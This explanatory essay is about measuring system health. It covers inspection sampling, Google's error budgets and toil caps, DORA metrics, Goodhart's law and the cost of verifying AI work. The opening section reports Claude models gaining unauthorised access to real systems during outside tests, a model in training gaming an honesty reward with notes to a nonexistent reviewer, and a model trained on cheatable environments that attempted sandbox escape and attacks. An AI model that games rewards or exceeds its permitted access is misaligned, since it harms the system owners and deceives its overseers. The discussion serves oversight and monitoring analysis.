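AI developers have to maintain their own systems too. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers moved as well, and product teams paused most new features. Anthropic published this account on 31 August, a month after disclosing that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests.

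The discovery of such incidents can't have prompted Anthropic's security drive. The drive began in early April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer, but the company didn't start reviewing its test records for these incidents until July.

The reassignment shows that Anthropic was willing to give up visible output for maintenance. Anyone who judged the company by new features that spring would have seen a slowdown, much as the machine shop's output fell when it caught up on servicing. But the move doesn't prove that Anthropic had neglected security. Anthropic says its exposure was growing faster than its defences, because its newest model was a more attractive target and its staff were using far more autonomous agents. Even a company with well-maintained systems could need a sudden burst of work if the threat grew that quickly.

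The same post has clearer evidence that maintenance fell behind. Anthropic trains models in environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could check them, and messy code had built up around them. In April it froze changes for about a month. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat. The post gives no earlier figure, so it isn't clear how quickly the problem had grown.

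Faulty scoring is a particular danger because cheating raises the score. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with this flaw. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its restricted computing environment and attack other systems to a greater degree than it had before that training, and to a greater degree than several public models. A far smaller share of environments is flawed in normal training, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect better than its likely size.

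Monitoring caught one such problem early. In February, staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to a reviewer who didn't exist and adding excessive caveats to gain a reward meant for honesty. They discarded three days of training and changed the environments. In other cases, automated monitors flagged faulty environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings and the environments stayed in use.

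Anthropic monitored outside tests less closely, generally reviewing only a sample of the records after the tests had finished. In a letter to the company, the office of US Rep. Casar points out that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would have found the incidents.

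## Which measures show the state of the system, and do they survive becoming targets?

Anthropic had records of its models' incidents for months before anybody read them. A measure of system health helps only if somebody looks at it in time and it still reflects the system's health once people know they are judged by it. Six kinds of measure could cover what an output metric misses.

| Measure | What it detects | How early | Cost | Main way it fails |
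|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance hours | Upkeep that people have stopped doing | In the first month | Low | Hours can be wasted or mislabelled |
| Inspection of condition | Wear, faults, missing documents | Before output falls | High per item | A small sample misses rare faults |
| Effort per unit of output | Hidden repair work, lost capability | When repairs start to take up time | Moderate | People don't record the extra effort |
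| Failures and rework | Faults that somebody has noticed | After the harm | Low | Serious failures are rare and late |
| Stress tests | Lost spare capacity, unknown dependence | Whenever somebody runs one | High | The real disturbance is a different one |
| Net output | Production that uses up capability | In the first month | High | Nobody knows what the lost capability is worth |

Hours are the easiest measure to collect. Google Cloud advises teams to estimate every month or quarter how much time they spend on each type of work, using tickets, surveys and records of urgent call-outs. In the machine shop, such an estimate would have shown the missing servicing at once, before capability fell. But Du Pont spent more on maintenance than its rivals yet had worse plants, so a useful record has to separate planned upkeep from emergency repairs.

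Effort per unit of output includes the work needed to keep a figure steady. On the hypothetical hospital ward, the time the nurse spent on care and fixes rose by 17% in five months, before she had to skip any care. The hospital would have to adjust this measure for how ill its patients were.

### How many components should an inspector check?

Inspection measures the stock directly. An inspector opens the lathe and looks at the bearings, or reads a piece of code closely enough to find out whether it does what its documentation describes. Nobody can do this for everything, so the inspector takes a random sample. If a share p of the components is degraded, the chance that n inspections find at least one of them is:

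**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If 10% of components are degraded, each inspection has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 22 inspections all find nothing is 0.9²², or about 10%, so they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one degraded component.

| Share degraded | Inspections for a 90% chance | Inspections for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 |
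| 1% | 230 | 299 |

If the share of degraded components drops from 10% to 2%, an inspector needs roughly five times as many checks. The size of the plant hardly matters unless it is small. An inspector needs 22 checks for a plant with 5,000 components or five million, and 20 for a plant with 100.

These numbers hold only if the inspector always recognises a degraded component. If she misses 30% of them, the share she can find drops from 10% to 7%, and she needs 32 inspections instead of 22. The sample also has to be random, because staff who choose which machines to show her will probably choose good ones.

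Random inspections can find no faults even when some components are degraded. After 29 inspections with no faults, the inspector can be about 95% confident that less than 10% of the components are degraded, but 5% might well be. If one of a plant's 100 components is dangerously worn, 22 random inspections have only a 22% chance of including it. The faulty level transmitter at Texas City was that kind of component. A plant should check such parts in every round of inspections and sample the rest at random.

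### Taking away a support on purpose

A component can look sound even if the system around it couldn't cope with its failure. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter in Google's book on running reliable services, describes an internal service called Chubby that was so dependable that other teams came to assume it would always be available. In any quarter when real failures hadn't pushed Chubby below its availability target, Google's engineers took it down deliberately. These outages exposed unreasonable dependencies on Chubby soon after teams added them.

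The machine shop could run a similar stress test by asking its two machinists to stay home for a few Saturdays. The owner would soon learn that the bearings were failing. Doctors who regularly work without AI test their own skill in the same way.

Another kind of test adds a fault instead of removing a support. A software company could plant 20 known faults in changes awaiting review, count how many its reviewers catch, and remove the rest before release. This estimates the share of errors caught, which the insurer in the earlier example needed and didn't have. But if reviewers catch 12 of the 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones. Some tests are too dangerous to run at all, such as withdrawing nurses from a hospital ward to see whether patients get worse.

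### Net output

National accountants subtract the wear on buildings and machines from gross domestic product to get net domestic product. A shop could correct its output metric the same way, by subtracting the value of any capability it lost during the month and adding the value of any it gained.

In the earlier simulation, the shop normally made 80 units a period. If it loses one unit of capability and then goes back to normal maintenance, it makes 0.8 fewer units in the next period, and the shortfall shrinks by 5% each period after that. The total shortfall is 0.8/0.05, or 16 units of output.

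| Share of time on maintenance | Output | Change in capability | Value of the change | Net output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (normal) | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 10% | 90 | −2.5 | −40 | 50 |
| 30% | 70 | +2.5 | +40 | 110 |

Net output ranks the three policies correctly in the first period, even when the machines wear a fifth as fast. At that slower rate, capability falls by only 0.5, but each unit of capability takes longer to recover and is worth 80 units of output, so the loss is still 40. That loss took 26 periods to appear in the ordinary output figure.

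Nobody in a real shop would know the value of 16. A manager who estimated it at 4 would subtract 10 units from 90 and conclude that cutting maintenance made no difference. Ordinary depreciation doesn't solve this, because accountants usually calculate it from a machine's expected life, so a neglected lathe loses value on paper at the same rate as a well-kept one. To get a meaningful net figure, a shop would have to inspect its machines first.

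### Google's error budgets

Google has used health measures to decide when its developers may release new code. Its product developers build features, and its site reliability engineers keep services running. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, the company largely judges developers by speed and reliability engineers by reliability, so the two groups disagree about how much testing is enough. They use an error budget to settle the question.

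Product managers set a target for the service's reliability over a quarter, and an automatic monitoring system measures its actual reliability. The error budget is the amount of failure the target permits. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of 99.99% can fail 250 of them. A target of 99.9% uptime allows 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days, as Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018) calculate in a Google blog post. Developers can release new code while some of the budget remains. If they use it up, releases stop and engineers work on testing and resilience until the service recovers.

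This rule reverses the capability trap, because a shortfall adds time to maintenance, whereas in the simulated shop it made the manager cut that time. Developers also gain a reason to test their own code, because an outage could block their next launch.

Google doesn't aim for perfect reliability, because users wouldn't notice it and it costs too much. In the chapter's example, a service earns $1 million and fails 0.1% of its requests. Cutting failures to 0.01% would bring in another $900, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than that.

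The budget has several weaknesses. It usually counts every failed request equally, though a new customer's failed sign-up matters more than a phone's single failed check for email. Google notes that a team may loosen its target if it is having trouble launching features, and that the scheme depends on reliability engineers having the authority to stop a launch. A service can also stay within its budget because its staff are working frantically, and Google warns that a team which bases its target on current performance may commit itself to "heroic efforts".

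Google's cap on toil covers some of that gap. *Eliminating Toil* defines toil as work that is manual, repetitive and possible to automate, that grows with the service, and that leaves the service no better than before. Restarting a crashed program by hand is toil, while writing software to restart it is engineering. The goal is to keep toil below half of each reliability engineer's time, because unchecked toil tends to expand to fill the whole week. On-call duty sets a minimum, since each engineer in a team of six spends two weeks out of six on call, or 33% of the time. In a team of eight, the figure is 25%.

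Google's quarterly surveys put average toil at about 33%, but some engineers reported none and others 80%. A manager who saw only the average would think every engineer was under the cap. The half of the week reserved for engineering isn't all maintenance, since Google also counts adding features to a service as engineering. These chapters explain how the two rules work, but they don't compare teams that follow them with teams that don't, so they don't show how much the rules help.

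### Do the DORA metrics predict anything?

Many other software companies use metrics from DORA, a research programme at Google. Harvey lists five in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*. A deployment is the release of a change to the software's users.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Change lead time | Time from saving a change to deploying it |
| Deployment frequency | Deployments in a given period |
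| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from a deployment that needs urgent attention |
| Change fail rate | Share of deployments that need urgent attention afterwards |
| Deployment rework rate | Share of deployments that were unplanned and followed an incident |

The first three metrics describe throughput, and the last two describe instability. DORA added the rework rate in 2024, when its researchers suspected that the change fail rate was a proxy for how much work a team had to redo. If three of a team's ten deployments are unplanned repairs, its rework rate is 30% (CD Foundation, 2025).

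Harvey, who leads DORA, writes that these metrics predict how well an organisation performs and how its staff feel. The evidence comes mainly from surveys, and the 2025 survey had nearly 5,000 respondents (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). The main problem, which a large sample doesn't fix, is that the same person describes both the team's deployments and the organisation's success. Someone who enjoys her job may rate both too highly. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) quotes the report's careful wording, which is about what one person "will report" compared with a similar person. A stronger test would compare metrics from deployment records with the organisation's results a year or two later.

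A manager relying on these metrics would also misjudge some groups of teams in the survey. DORA's *2025 state of ai assisted software development* (2025) sorts respondents into seven profiles. In one (7% of respondents), teams have successful products and little friction but deploy slowly and unreliably. In another (17%), the systems are stable but the staff are burnt out and achieve little. The report acknowledges that the five metrics don't show what causes a team's results. A team might deploy rarely because of technical debt, bureaucracy or exhaustion.

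Instability also counts only failures that somebody notices. At the company that doubled its pull requests, people reviewed a smaller share of the code, yet the revert rate, which is closely related to the change fail rate, stayed flat.

AI may be weakening one of DORA's best-known findings. Harvey writes that speed and stability aren't a trade-off, since most teams do well on both or badly on both. But *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) summarizes that year's research as showing that AI improves throughput while often reducing stability. If that continues, fast deployment will become a poorer sign of a healthy team, even if nobody tries to game the metric.

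### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

A useful correlation can also fail because people start to rely on it. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, proposed that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Her version is stronger because Goodhart's describes only a tendency.

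The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1976 that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His claim is broader than Goodhart's law, which is about losing information, because it includes the risk that the system itself gets worse.

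Suppose teams that often update their documentation also tend to have sound code. A manager notices this and starts rewarding updates. Programmers then make trivial edits, and the number of updates no longer indicates which teams have sound code, as Goodhart's law predicts. If those edits take time that programmers used to spend on review, the code also gets worse, as Campbell's law predicts.

Neither law specifies how much a measure will be distorted when it becomes a target. English hospitals distorted some decisions to meet the four-hour target, yet deaths apparently still fell. In practice, the size of the effect depends on how much easier it is to improve the figure than to improve the system.

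### Which health measures are easiest to game?

Maintenance hours are probably the easiest measure to game, because the people being judged usually write the record. A machinist can log an hour of servicing without doing it. Net output is nearly as easy to game for a manager who chooses the value of lost capability.

The DORA metrics take only slightly more effort to game. Harvey warns against goals such as requiring every application to deploy several times a day by the end of the year. A team could meet that goal by splitting its work into smaller deployments, which would also improve its change fail rate. If two of ten deployments fail, the rate is 20%. If the team splits the same work into 40 deployments and four fail, the rate drops to 10%, although there are twice as many failures. A manager can't treat splitting as proof of gaming, because Harvey also recommends smaller changes as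 good practice, since they are easier to understand and undo. The rework rate is simpler to game, because a team can avoid an unplanned deployment by holding a repair for its next scheduled release, which leaves users with the fault for longer.

Failures that customers can see are much harder to hide, but they appear late. Unannounced inspections and stress tests give early warning and are hard to fake, since the simplest way to pass a surprise check of a randomly chosen bearing is to keep all the bearings in good condition. They are also the most expensive measures, so an organisation that wants early warning usually has to pay for them or rely on a cheaper figure that people can fake.

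### Four ways to protect a measure

Random audits make easily collected figures more trustworthy. Suppose the shop's owner checks a random 5% of servicing records against the machines themselves. A machinist who invents one record has a 5% chance of being caught, but one who invents 30 has a 79% chance. Light auditing is therefore much more likely to catch habitual faking than an occasional lie. The auditor also has to open the machine, since a forged form looks just like an honest one.

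People can't alter performance figures that someone independent collects. Some English ambulance staff "corrected" their own response times, an opportunity Google's developers lack because they don't measure their own uptime. But independence protects only the measurement, not the choice of target or the response to the findings. Google's product managers still set the target. Months before the Texas City explosion, independent consultants reported that employees feared a catastrophe, but the report didn't prevent it.

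Organisations can also use a measure for learning without tying pay to it. Harvey advises teams to use the DORA metrics to track their own progress instead of competing with one another. Leaving a measure out of pay gives people less reason to game it, but they may neglect the work it measures if their bonus still depends on output. BP stopped counting closed process safety actions in its bonus formula in 2003, and the share of actions closed then fell. Using health measures only for learning is therefore safer when pay doesn't depend on output either, or when workers own the equipment.

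Reserving time for maintenance avoids much of the measurement problem. In the earlier simulation, an accident cut the shop's capability from 100 to 95, and the manager kept output at 80 by taking time from maintenance until there was none left. If he had protected the normal 20%, output would have dropped to 76 at once and then slowly recovered. By period 10 it would have reached 77.6, compared with 75.1 when he chased the target, and the gap would keep growing. The pressure to break the rule is strongest at the start, when output is four units lower. Managers also have to check how people use the time, because an hour reserved for maintenance can easily go to new features.

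### Is human checking the scarce input?

All four remedies need people who can tell good work from bad. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this ability is becoming the main limit on what an economy can gain from AI. Their model gives each task a cost to automate and a cost to verify:

**cost to automate = difficulty / computing power**

**cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result is known / expert's experience**

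Computing power here includes the knowledge that AI systems can reuse. As it grows, the cost of automating any task falls towards zero. The cost of verifying the work doesn't fall with it, because verification depends on people and on how long mistakes take to appear. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, but a bad investment can take years. Firms therefore find more and more tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and competition pushes them to automate those tasks anyway.

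The model measures the resulting harm as follows:

**harmful output = (1 − alignment) × (1 − share verified) × amount of AI work**

Alignment is how closely the AI's work matches what people intended, from 0 to 1. If an AI does 1,000 units of work with alignment of 0.9 and people verify 60% of it, 400 units go unverified and a tenth of those, 40 units, are harmful. If the AI does ten times as much work at the same alignment and the verified share halves, harmful output rises to 700 units. Catalini and colleagues call this output a hidden debt, because it passes the available tests and counts as production until the fault appears.

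The cost of verification can also rise over time. In the model, experts gain experience through routine work or deliberate practice and lose it without them. If AI does half of the routine work and deliberate practice doesn't make up the difference, experience eventually halves and the cost of verifying doubles. This is another form of the capability trap, in which expertise is the stock that runs down.

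Under one of the paper's formal results, the share of tasks that AI can cheaply do and people can check must shrink when people become less able to check, even as AI improves. This is too strong. Suppose people can check 80 of 100 tasks, and AI can cheaply do 30 of those 80 and nothing else, so the share is 30%. If people can later check only 70 tasks, but AI can cheaply do 60 of them, the share rises to 60%. The result holds in the extreme case where AI can cheaply do everything. Before then, a lot depends on whether AI first takes over the tasks that are easy to check.

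The paper's forecasts go well beyond its model. Its introduction predicts that AI will transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months, and it warns of a "Hollow Economy" with high measured output and little real benefit. The model contains no dates, takes the growth of computing power as given, and uses curves that are illustrations, not estimates from data. The model shows how unverified output could grow, but not whether or when it will reach a dangerous level. The company that tripled its pull requests while its pool of reviewers grew by half is consistent with growth in unverified output.

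AI can do part of the checking, as automated reviewers already do. Catalini and colleagues account for this partly by defining verification as only the checks that still need human judgement. Once a check becomes measurable, like a software test, they reclassify it as execution. This definition guarantees that human judgement will be the bottleneck, so the important question is how much work still requires it. They accept that people can safely use AI wherever checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with mathematical proofs.

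For other work, Catalini and colleagues argue that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes are faulty. A checker that catches 80% of faults, whatever their kind, leaves two. If neither system can recognise five of the ten faults, the checker catches four of the other five and leaves six. Adding a second, similar checker would still leave about five. Because of the shared blind spot, the first checker would also flag four changes instead of eight, which a manager could mistake for better code. The danger is therefore plausible, but Catalini and colleagues assume that shared errors are a large problem and don't measure them. People have blind spots too. At Anthropic, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings from automated monitors.

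Sampling is another reason to doubt that human checking has to keep pace with AI output. In the example with shared blind spots, 96 changes pass the checker and six of them, about 6%, are faulty. At that rate, a person who closely inspects 36 randomly chosen changes of those that pass has a 90% chance of finding at least one fault, whether the company merges 10,000 changes a month or a million. A small group of experts could therefore monitor how well the AI checker works. They would still miss most faults, so sampling suits software that a team can repair later much better than a refinery, where one missed fault could kill people.
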